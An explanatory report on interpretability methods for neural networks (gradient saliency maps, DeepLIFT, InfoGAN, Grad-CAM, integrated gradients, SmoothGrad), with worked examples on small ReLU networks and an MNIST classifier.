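# Gradient visualisation, DeepLIFT and InfoGAN: what they show about neural networks

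## What can be looked at inside a trained network?

Gradient visualisation, DeepLIFT and InfoGAN are methods for finding out what a neural network has learned. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure sets those numbers from examples, so nobody writes down the rules the program follows. Gradient visualisation measures how strongly one of the network's outputs responds to small changes in the input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) compares an output with the output for a neutral input, and divides the difference among the parts of the network that produced it. InfoGAN trains an image-generating network so that a few of its input numbers control features a person can recognise, such as the slant of a handwritten digit.

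*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought gradient visualisation to large image classifiers and credited earlier work by Erhan and colleagues (2009) and Baehrens and colleagues (2010). *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to describe DeepLIFT, in an early version that *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) replaced. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of the same name, which extends a kind of image generator that Goodfellow and colleagues had invented two years earlier.

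### A network small enough to describe in full

Classifying handwritten digits is the standard toy problem for neural networks. The MNIST dataset holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled from 0 to 9. *Deep learning on MNIST*, a tutorial for the Python library NumPy, gives complete code for a network that classifies these images and is about as simple as a useful one can be.

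The network has three layers. The input layer is the image, written as 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The "hidden" layer, so called because it is neither input nor output, has 100 neurons. The output layer has ten neurons, one per digit.

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through some simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. Write $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight from pixel $i$ to hidden neuron $j$. The neuron's activation is then

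$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij}\Big)$$

The "max with zero" is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without it, the hidden layer would add nothing, because the second layer would be taking weighted sums of weighted sums, which is the same as taking one weighted sum.

Each output neuron takes a weighted sum of the 100 hidden activations, with no ReLU this time. If $v_{jc}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to class $c$, the class score is

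$$s_c = \sum_j h_j v_{jc}$$

The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Computing the scores from the pixels is called the forward pass. The network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 adjustable weights. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's sum, but this example omits biases for simplicity.

Many classifiers add one more step, the softmax, which turns the scores (also called logits) into probabilities that sum to one:

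$$P_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

People who want to explain a classifier mostly work with its class scores rather than its probabilities. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.67. Lowering the middle score to 0 raises that probability to 0.79, even though the top class's score hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues chose scores because a method that raises the probability of "dog" may do so by removing evidence for "cat".

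### Backpropagation

The weights start out random, between −0.1 and 0.1 in the NumPy tutorial. Training measures the error between the ten scores and the correct answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The tutorial uses only 1,000 of the training images to save time. After one pass through them, the network classifies 58% of its test images correctly, and after fifteen passes, about 78%.

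To shift 79,400 weights in the right direction, the training procedure needs the rate at which the error changes with each one. Together these rates form the gradient, which backpropagation computes efficiently. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the procedure for training networks and reported that the hidden units came to represent important features of the task. The rest of this report more or less assumes this, because there would be little point in inspecting hidden neurons that represented nothing in particular.

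Backpropagation is the chain rule from calculus, applied one step at a time from the output backwards. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, gives an example with three inputs. The function is $f = (x + y) \cdot z$, with $x = -2$, $y = 5$ and $z = -4$. The forward pass gives $x + y = 3$ and then $f = -12$.

The next step is to work backwards from $f$. At the multiplication, $f$ changes with the sum $x + y$ at a rate equal to the other factor, −4, and with $z$ at a rate of 3. At the addition, the sum changes one for one with $x$. Multiplying the two rates along the path from $f$ back to $x$ gives −4. As a check, raising $x$ by 0.1, to −1.9, moves $f$ to −12.4, a change of −4 times 0.1.

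Each step multiplies the rate arriving from the output side by its own local rate and passes the product back. It needs no other information about the rest of the network, so the method works on networks of any size.

In the digit classifier, suppose we want to know how the score for "7" responds to one pixel. The score changes with hidden neuron $j$ at the rate $v_{j7}$, simply the connecting weight. At the ReLU, as Nerrise shows, the rate passes through unchanged if the neuron's sum was positive and becomes zero otherwise. Then it picks up the weight $w_{ij}$ from the pixel. Add up the results over all hidden neurons:

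$$\frac{\partial s_7}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, v_{j7}$$

A made-up example shows why it matters which neurons are active. Suppose a pixel feeds neuron A with weight 0.1 and neuron B with weight −0.2, and these feed the "7" score with weights 0.5 and 0.3. If an image activates both neurons, the gradient is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so brightening the pixel lowers the score very slightly. If another image activates only A, the gradient is 0.05, so brightening the same pixel raises the score. The weights are the same in both cases, so the gradient with respect to a pixel depends on the image as well as the network.

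(A warning to anyone who reuses the tutorial's code for this: its ReLU step is faulty. The code checks whether each activation is at least zero, but only after ReLU has removed all the negative values, so the check always succeeds and inactive neurons are never blocked at that step. The network evidently learns anyway, but the same line would give wrong gradients for a pixel.)

Gradient visualisation computes gradients in the same way as training. Training uses them to adjust the weights while the image stays fixed. Gradient visualisation leaves the trained weights unchanged and takes the gradient of a class score with respect to pixels or activations.

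### Networks that run the other way

The digit network is a classifier, which takes an image and outputs scores. A generator does roughly the reverse, taking random numbers and producing an image that typically resembles the training images without copying any of them.

The MNIST generator that Chen and colleagues trained takes 74 numbers as input. Ten of them encode a choice among ten options, two are continuous values between −1 and 1, and the other 62 are noise. All 74 pass through a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, then one of 6,272, and two further layers expand the result into a 28 × 28 image. Each layer has weights and activations, as in the classifier.

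The biggest difference is in the training. A generator has no correct answer to compare its output with, because nobody has specified which image a given set of random numbers should produce. A generative adversarial network (the "GAN" in InfoGAN) solves this by training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. This training doesn't require labelled images, so a generator can learn to produce convincing sevens even if nobody has labelled any image as a 7.

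### Three different questions

Anyone with a trained network's file can inspect all its weights and activations. The digit classifier has 79,400 weights and produces 100 hidden activations for each image. Printing these numbers explains very little, and the problem gets worse as networks grow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. A list of all those operations would be a complete explanation, but no human could use it. Any practical method has to leave out most of the detail, and what it keeps depends on the question.

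A gradient measures how sensitive a network's output is to a small change in its input. One example is the rate at which the score for "7" would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter.

DeepLIFT divides the difference between a network's score for an input and its score for a reference input among the pixels or hidden neurons. For example, the score for "7" may be higher for a particular image than for an all-black square. DeepLIFT gives each pixel, or each hidden neuron, a share of that difference. This set of shares is called an attribution, and it adds up to the full difference.

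Sensitivity and attribution are easy to confuse, but they can correctly rank the same pixels differently. Suppose a score equals $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and an image has a black first pixel ($x_1 = 0$) and a white second pixel ($x_2 = 1$). The score is 0.5, and it is four times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. But compared with an all-black image, the whole 0.5 comes from the second pixel, because the first pixel is black in both images. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the distinction with a car detector. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is "what makes this image a car?"

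InfoGAN is used to find which feature of an image a chosen generator input controls, and it doesn't involve scores. A researcher varies one of the 74 input numbers, holds the others fixed, and sees how the image changes. If the digit tilts and otherwise stays much the same, that number has come to represent slant. Slant is then a latent factor, an underlying way in which the images vary that affects the pixels but isn't recorded in any single one.

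### Where the hidden activations come in

DeepLIFT gives insight into a network through its layer activations. Gradient visualisation can also be described this way, but the description fits InfoGAN only loosely.

A gradient can start or stop at any layer, so it can show how a hidden neuron responds to the pixels or how a score responds to a hidden neuron. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the technique applies to the activities of any layer, though they chose to visualise the class scores. In the small digit classifier, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so its gradient with respect to neuron $j$ is the weight $v_{jc}$ for every image. With more layers in between, the gradient varies from image to image and is worth computing.

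*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about an image classifier called GoogLeNet, makes a good case for studying the hidden layers. GoogLeNet, like most image networks, is convolutional, meaning it applies the same feature detectors at every position in the image. A layer's activations therefore form a block with two dimensions for position and a third for the detector. A single pixel's colour means little by itself, but some of these detectors respond to things like floppy ears. Multiplying such a detector's activation by the gradient of the "labrador retriever" score gives an estimate of how much the floppy ears mattered to that score. However, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, that gradient explanations of internal neurons are only as valid as the straight-line approximation behind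 them, and that they do not directly establish causes.

DeepLIFT depends on activations. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, and records every neuron's activation both times. Shrikumar and colleagues then trace the differences between the two runs back from the output to the pixels. The digit classifier is an unusually simple case because it has no biases. When the reference is an all-black image, every weighted sum is zero, and so is every hidden activation and score, so each neuron's difference from reference is just its ordinary activation. Most networks have biases, so the reference run produces nonzero activations too. A neuron that is inactive for the actual image may have been active for the reference, and DeepLIFT counts that difference even though the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero.

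InfoGAN's codes, by contrast, are inputs rather than hidden activations. Before training, the researcher decides how many codes there will be and what values they can take. For MNIST, there is one code with ten equally likely values and two codes drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Training determines what the codes mean by rewarding the generator for producing images from which a second network can recover them. This doesn't require anyone to inspect a hidden neuron. The codes do affect the activations of every later layer, as any network's inputs do.

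### One prediction or a whole network, a finished network or a new one

Some methods show which pixels mattered in one photograph, while others show what the network treats as a typical dog. Montavon and colleagues call the first kind of result an "explanation", meaning the features that contributed to a decision on a given example. They call the second an "interpretation", meaning the translation of an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at. Gradients can produce either. A single backward pass gives a saliency map for one image, and Simonyan and colleagues also used repeated gradient steps to build an artificial image for an entire class. DeepLIFT explains one input at a time, so using it to learn about the network in general requires collecting many explanations. An InfoGAN code, if it works as intended, describes the generator across all the images it can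 produce.

The methods also differ in when a researcher can use them. Räuker and colleagues separate "post hoc" techniques, which interpret a network after training, from "intrinsic" ones, which change the training to make the network easier to study. Gradients and DeepLIFT are post hoc and don't change the network's weights, while InfoGAN is intrinsic. Gilpin and colleagues divide the field in much the same way. They group input gradients and DeepLIFT as ways of mapping what was salient in a computation, and put training for disentangled representations in a separate group of systems built to be explainable. InfoGAN aims for such representations, in which each dimension matches one factor of variation.

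A hospital with a trained network for reading X-rays could compute gradients or DeepLIFT scores for it right away. To use InfoGAN, the hospital would have to train a new generator on its X-rays. By seeing what the codes control, it could learn about that generator and those images, but it would understand the network already reading its X-rays no better than before.

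## What does the gradient of a score show, and when does it miss what mattered?

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by starting with a classifier simple enough that it is clear which pixels matter. They then treated a deep network as if it were such a classifier for images close to a particular one.

### From a weighted sum to a saliency map

In the simple classifier, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

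$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and $w_c$ is a list of weights, one per pixel. If one pixel has a weight of 5 and another a weight of −1, changing the brightness of the first moves the score five times as far as the same change to the second. So the size of the weight, ignoring its sign, is a reasonable measure of how much the pixel matters to the class.

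A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels. But calculus allows us to replace a complicated function, near a chosen point, with the straight line (or flat plane) that touches it there. This is the first-order Taylor expansion. Near an image $I_0$ it gives

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights of this stand-in classifier are the gradient of the score, which backpropagation computes in one pass. For a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, the approximation is exact as long as the change is too small to switch any neuron on or off. Each ReLU then keeps either copying its input or outputting zero, so the whole network acts as one weighted sum. The approximation fails when a change is large enough to switch neurons, and this causes most of the problems with gradients.

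A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets a value of 0.05, the largest absolute value of the three. Repeating this for every pixel gives the saliency map. The bright pixels are those where a small change moves the score most. Simonyan and colleagues made each map in their paper by averaging ten such maps, computed from cropped and mirrored copies of the same photograph.

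A map of the gradient's absolute values shows where the score is sensitive, but not whether the pixels there count for or against the class. One reason to drop the sign is that it can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. Brightening the ball's pixels raises the "ball" score if it is white on a dark background and lowers the score if it is dark on a bright background, though the pixels matter equally in both cases. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On MNIST, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

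### Finding objects without being told where they are

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program has to draw a box around the object in a photograph. They had trained their network on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes but not with the object's position.

They computed a saliency map for each of the network's five most likely classes. They took the most salient 5% of the pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then used these colours to divide the photograph into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of object.

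The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, meaning that none of its five answers was right for that share of the test photographs. The challenge winner, which did learn from boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before had also learned from boxes and had an error of 50.0%.

So the gradient is large on the object often enough to be useful, and a network can learn where objects are from labels that only name them. It's harder to say how much of the result is due to the gradients, because the colour segmentation also contributed. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They report no comparison in which the same segmentation starts from somewhere else, such as the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put things.

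A deeper problem is that a box in the right place doesn't establish that the network relied on what is inside it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlighted the leaf. If the network used the leaf, a map that includes it is accurate, but a test based on boxes would give it a lower score. The same problem applies to medical images. In *Propagating Transparency*, Somani, Horsch and colleagues (2024) report that some gradient-based methods produce maps that closely match experts' annotations of tumours. This is encouraging, but a map can match those annotations without showing what the network used.

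Covering up part of the image is a more direct check. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The drawback is that each position of the square needs its own forward pass.

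### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus were mainly interested in hidden neurons. To see what had activated one, they used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the classifier's layers in reverse. It starts from the chosen neuron's activation, with all others in the layer set to zero, and repeats three steps until it reaches the pixels:

- Unpool. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The deconvnet puts the signal back where that largest activation was.
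- Rectify. It replaces negative values with zero.
- Filter. It applies the layer's own feature detectors, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet has the same unpooling and filtering steps as backpropagation and differs only in how it treats the ReLU. Backpropagation passes a gradient only through active neurons, while the deconvnet passes any positive signal, whether or not the neuron was active. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only if it is positive and the neuron was active.

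Four neurons are enough to cover every combination of signs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from the output side | 5 | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

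Neuron 2 is inactive, so a small change in its input has no effect, yet the deconvnet passes on a signal of 4. Neuron 3 is active and lowers the score, but only the plain gradient reflects this. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

People used them anyway because the pictures looked good and were sometimes useful. Zeiler and Fergus found that the photographs that most strongly activated one feature detector seemed to have nothing in common until the deconvnet highlighted the grass in the background of each. Deconvnet pictures of an earlier network's first two layers also revealed gaps and artefacts, so Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's detectors from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The new network classified images better, which is decent evidence that the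 pictures had revealed a real problem. Springenberg and colleagues found that, in the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation produced sharp, detailed images.

The sharpness of these maps may be misleading, though. Smilkov and colleagues compared methods on photographs that contain two objects, such as a cat and a dog, and guided backpropagation seemed to be the worst at producing different maps for the two classes. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory, cites a proof by Nie and colleagues that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation recover the input image and do not reflect the network's decision. If so, the maps are sharp because they largely reproduce the photograph. Researchers later tested the same concern in experiments on networks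 with randomised weights.

### Grad-CAM

A saliency map goes all the way back to the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops at the last convolutional layer, where the activations still have positions in the image. Write $A^k$ for the grid of activations of detector $k$. The method averages the gradient of the class score over the grid's cells (there are $Z$ of them), uses the average as a weight for the whole grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

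$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The last step is to enlarge $L$ to the size of the photograph and lay it on top as a heatmap.

Suppose a network has two detectors, each with activations on a two-by-two grid. The floppy-ear detector has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the grass detector has an activation of 6 in both bottom cells and 0 elsewhere. For the "labrador" score, the average gradient is 0.5 for ears and −0.1 for grass. Multiplying each detector's activations by its average gradient weights the detector without changing where it is active. Adding the results gives 2 in the top left cell, 0 in the top right and −0.6 in each bottom cell. Removing the negative values leaves only the top left cell, where the ear is.

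These maps are coarse because convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. Zeiler and Fergus's network reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a 6 by 6 grid by the end of the convolutional layers, so each cell stands for a patch about 37 pixels wide. Multiplying the heatmap by a guided backpropagation map adds fine detail, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the product then discards negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

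The averaging can also hide a detector that affects the score. If a detector's gradient is +1 in one cell and −1 in another, the average is zero and the detector drops out of the map, even though the score depends on it in both cells. Still, *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks, and few visualisation papers of the period ran a similar test.

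### Three networks to work by hand

A gradient can be correct and still be a poor guide to what produced an output. Three networks from Shrikumar and colleagues' paper, each with a single ReLU, show how. All three output zero when their inputs are zero, so zero is a convenient reference input.

**Network A** computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b)$$

With $a = b = 0$, the ReLU outputs 1 and $y$ is 0. With $a = b = 1$, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and $y$ is 1. Raising both inputs changes $y$ from 0 to 1, but at $a = b = 1$ the gradient is zero for both because the inactive ReLU blocks the backward signal.

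This is called saturation: either input alone would have been enough to bring $y$ to 1, so when both are present, changing one of them slightly has no effect. A dog detector whose score reaches its maximum when one ear is visible would behave the same way on an image with two. The zero gradient correctly measures how sensitive $y$ is to a small change in either input, but it does not explain why $y$ is 1.

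Changing the rule for passing the signal back through the ReLU doesn't help. Since $y$ falls when the ReLU's output rises, the signal arriving at the ReLU is −1, and the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard it. Covering one input at a time also fails, because the output is still 1 with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so both inputs would have to be covered at once to show that they matter.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a formal requirement that rules out this failure. They illustrate it with a one-input version, $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises $y$ from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. They require that if an input differs from the reference in a single feature, and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients don't meet this requirement, which they call sensitivity.

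**Network B** is a problem for gradient times input, a popular attempt to turn a gradient into an attribution. For a score that is a weighted sum, a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. The gradient plays the part of the weight in a deep network, so multiplying it by the pixel's value seems a sensible next step. It correctly divides the earlier score of $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, giving 0 to the black pixel and 0.5 to the white one. But consider

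$$y = \max(0,\ x - 10)$$

At $x = 9.99$, the output and the gradient are both 0, so gradient times input is 0. At $x = 10.01$, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 10.01. The attribution has risen by 10.01, although the output has risen by only 0.01. The attributions add up to the output if the constant, −10, is given a share of −10, since 10.01 − 10 = 0.01, but a heatmap of the inputs doesn't show that share.

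Smilkov and colleagues raise two further objections to the product when the inputs are pixels. A pixel with the value zero gets a product of zero whatever its gradient, so if black is zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none, which makes the map look sharper than the gradients justify.

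**Network C** outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(a, b)$, which a ReLU network can compute as

$$y = a - \max(0,\ a - b)$$

Take $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. The ReLU receives 1, so it is active, and $y = 3 - 1 = 2$. Input $a$ affects $y$ directly at a rate of 1 and through the ReLU at a rate of −1, so its two effects cancel. Input $b$ affects $y$ only through the ReLU, at a rate of 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and gradient times input attributes the whole output of 2 to $b$.

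That is less clearly a mistake here than in A or B. Raising $a$ would change nothing, since $b$ limits the output. But if $a$ had been 0, the output would have been 0 too, however large $b$ was. Shrikumar and colleagues call the result misleading because the operation needs both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" whether to credit only the smaller input or divide the credit equally.

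Guided backpropagation does worse here. It discards the signal arriving at the ReLU because that signal is −1, which leaves only the direct route from $a$. It therefore returns 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, the reverse of the plain gradient. But $\min(a, b)$ also equals $b - \max(0, b - a)$, and for a network built that way, guided backpropagation returns 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, even though the two networks give identical outputs for all inputs. The plain gradient is the same for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that any attribution method should have it.

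### Integrated gradients

In network A, the gradient is zero at the end of the journey from the reference to the input, but it wasn't zero all the way. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed collecting gradients along the whole route. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ (they call it a baseline) to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient over the line, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

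$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and $F$ is the network's output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

At any point on the line, each input contributes its gradient times its speed to the output's rate of change. Input $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$. Adding up an input's contributions over the whole line gives its integrated gradient, and the integrated gradients of all the inputs sum to the total change in the output. The corners in ReLU functions don't affect this result, because the line normally crosses them at single points.

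For network A, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the line. The ReLU is active until $2\alpha$ reaches 1, so the gradient for each input is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Each input moves by 1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so each gets a contribution of 0.5. The contributions add up to 1, which equals the change in the output.

For network B with $x = 10.01$, the gradient is 0 as the input moves from 0 to 10, and 1 from 10 to 10.01. The average gradient is therefore 0.01/10.01. Multiplying it by the distance of 10.01 gives an attribution of 0.01, which equals the output, and the attribution no longer jumps.

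The method fails on network C if the goal is to split the credit between the inputs. Along the line the inputs are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so $b$ is smaller at every point after the start and the gradient never changes. Input $a$ gets 3 × 0 = 0 and $b$ gets 2 × 1 = 2.

| | A ($a = b = 1$) | B ($x = 10.01$) | C ($a = 3$, $b = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in output from zero input | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
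| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 10.01 | 0 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 and 2 |

(DeepLIFT repairs A and B as well, and one of its rules divides the credit equally in C.)

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of points, usually 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. This can go wrong for network B, where the gradient is nonzero only in the last thousandth of the line. If we divide the line into 20 equal steps and take the gradient in the middle of each, every gradient is zero and so is the attribution. If we take it at the end of each step, the last gradient is 1 and the attribution is 0.5, which is fifty times too large. Completeness lets us detect such errors by checking whether the attributions add up to the difference between the two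 outputs.

Other paths also satisfy completeness, but they can divide the credit differently from the straight line. If we raise $a$ from 0 to 1 in network A before raising $b$, $y$ is already 1 by the time $b$ moves, so $a$ gets all the credit. In network C, raising $b$ first and then $a$ gives the whole 2 to $a$. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. An older method from economics, which averages the credit over every order in which the inputs could change, is also fair in this sense. It gives 1 and 1 on network C, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can change in far too many orders to try them all.

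Many more proofs of this kind have appeared since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several and observes that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They are therefore good reasons to prefer the straight line to some other single path, but they don't establish the right answer for network C. Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that distinguished a wrong attribution from strange behaviour by the network. If erasing the supposedly important pixels barely changes the score, the attribution may be wrong, or the network may be behaving strangely on a kind of image it has never seen.

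The result also depends on the reference input. The suggested reference for photographs is a black image, because the network's scores for it are close to zero. But a black pixel in the input then matches the reference, so its attribution is zero, and the black ball is again missing from the result.

How often real networks run into these problems seems to depend on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on an MNIST classifier, and concluded that saturation and threshold effects are probably uncommon there.

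### Why the maps look noisy

A saliency map for a photograph is speckled. The bright pixels cluster roughly around the object, but many others are scattered over the image for no visible reason. Smilkov and colleagues consider several explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is correct. The gradient may be a poor measure of importance, for instance because of saturation. Or the gradient may fluctuate so quickly from one image to the next that its value at any single image means little.

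They favour the last of these and offer some evidence. They took a photograph and added random noise in small steps, too little for a person to see. The network classified every image correctly, yet the gradient with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated substantially along the way, even relative to the largest gradient anywhere in the image.

A plausible mechanism is that each ReLU changes the gradient abruptly when it switches on or off, and a deep network has many ReLUs. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that in ReLU networks without skip connections (shortcuts that let a signal bypass some layers), gradients look more like white noise the deeper the network is. Skip connections reduce the effect a lot. The analysis covers networks at the start of training, when the weights are still random, so it only suggests what might happen in a trained network.

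If the trouble is rapid fluctuation, averaging should help. SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a saliency map for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Simonyan and colleagues used a mild form of the same idea when they averaged over ten cropped and mirrored images.

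In Network B, the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 10. With noise of standard deviation 1, the averaged gradient is the proportion of noisy copies that land above 10, so it rises gradually, from 49.6% at $x = 9.99$ to 50.4% at $x = 10.01$.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 randomly chosen photographs and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that they judged this by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map is. If the scattered pixels did matter to the network, removing them makes the map look better but less accurate. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledge that the sharpening could have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. The colour scale also has a large effect on the map. A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and unless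 one caps them (at the 99th percentile, say), the map can be almost entirely black. Deng and colleagues show the maps that nine methods produce for one photograph of a bird. The maps differ so much that, if a single right answer exists, at least some of them must be wrong about the network.

Averaging does very little to fix saturation. At $a = b = 1$ in network A, the ReLU switches back on only if the noise lowers the sum of the two inputs from 2 to below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input, the top of the recommended range if inputs run from 0 to 1, that happens in about one copy in 5,000. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad will nearly always return zero for both inputs, as the plain gradient does.

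## Which input would excite a neuron or a class score most?

A saliency map shows where small changes to a photograph would change a score. Activation maximisation repeatedly makes changes that raise the score, recomputing the gradient each time, to construct an input that makes a chosen neuron's activation or class score large. The result doesn't depend on any particular photograph, so it should show what the neuron or class responds to in general.

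### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method for hidden neurons. A simpler approach is to search the training images for the ones that activate a neuron most. But then someone has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and it's hard to tell which part of each image mattered. Erhan and colleagues searched over all possible images of a fixed size instead:

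$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\|x\|$ is the size of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a limit on size, there may be no best input, because doubling every pixel value doubles the output of a neuron that computes a plain weighted sum. If such a neuron has weights 3 and 4, the best input of size 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. This input is the weights divided by 5, so for first-layer neurons we can display the weights as a picture without searching for the best input.

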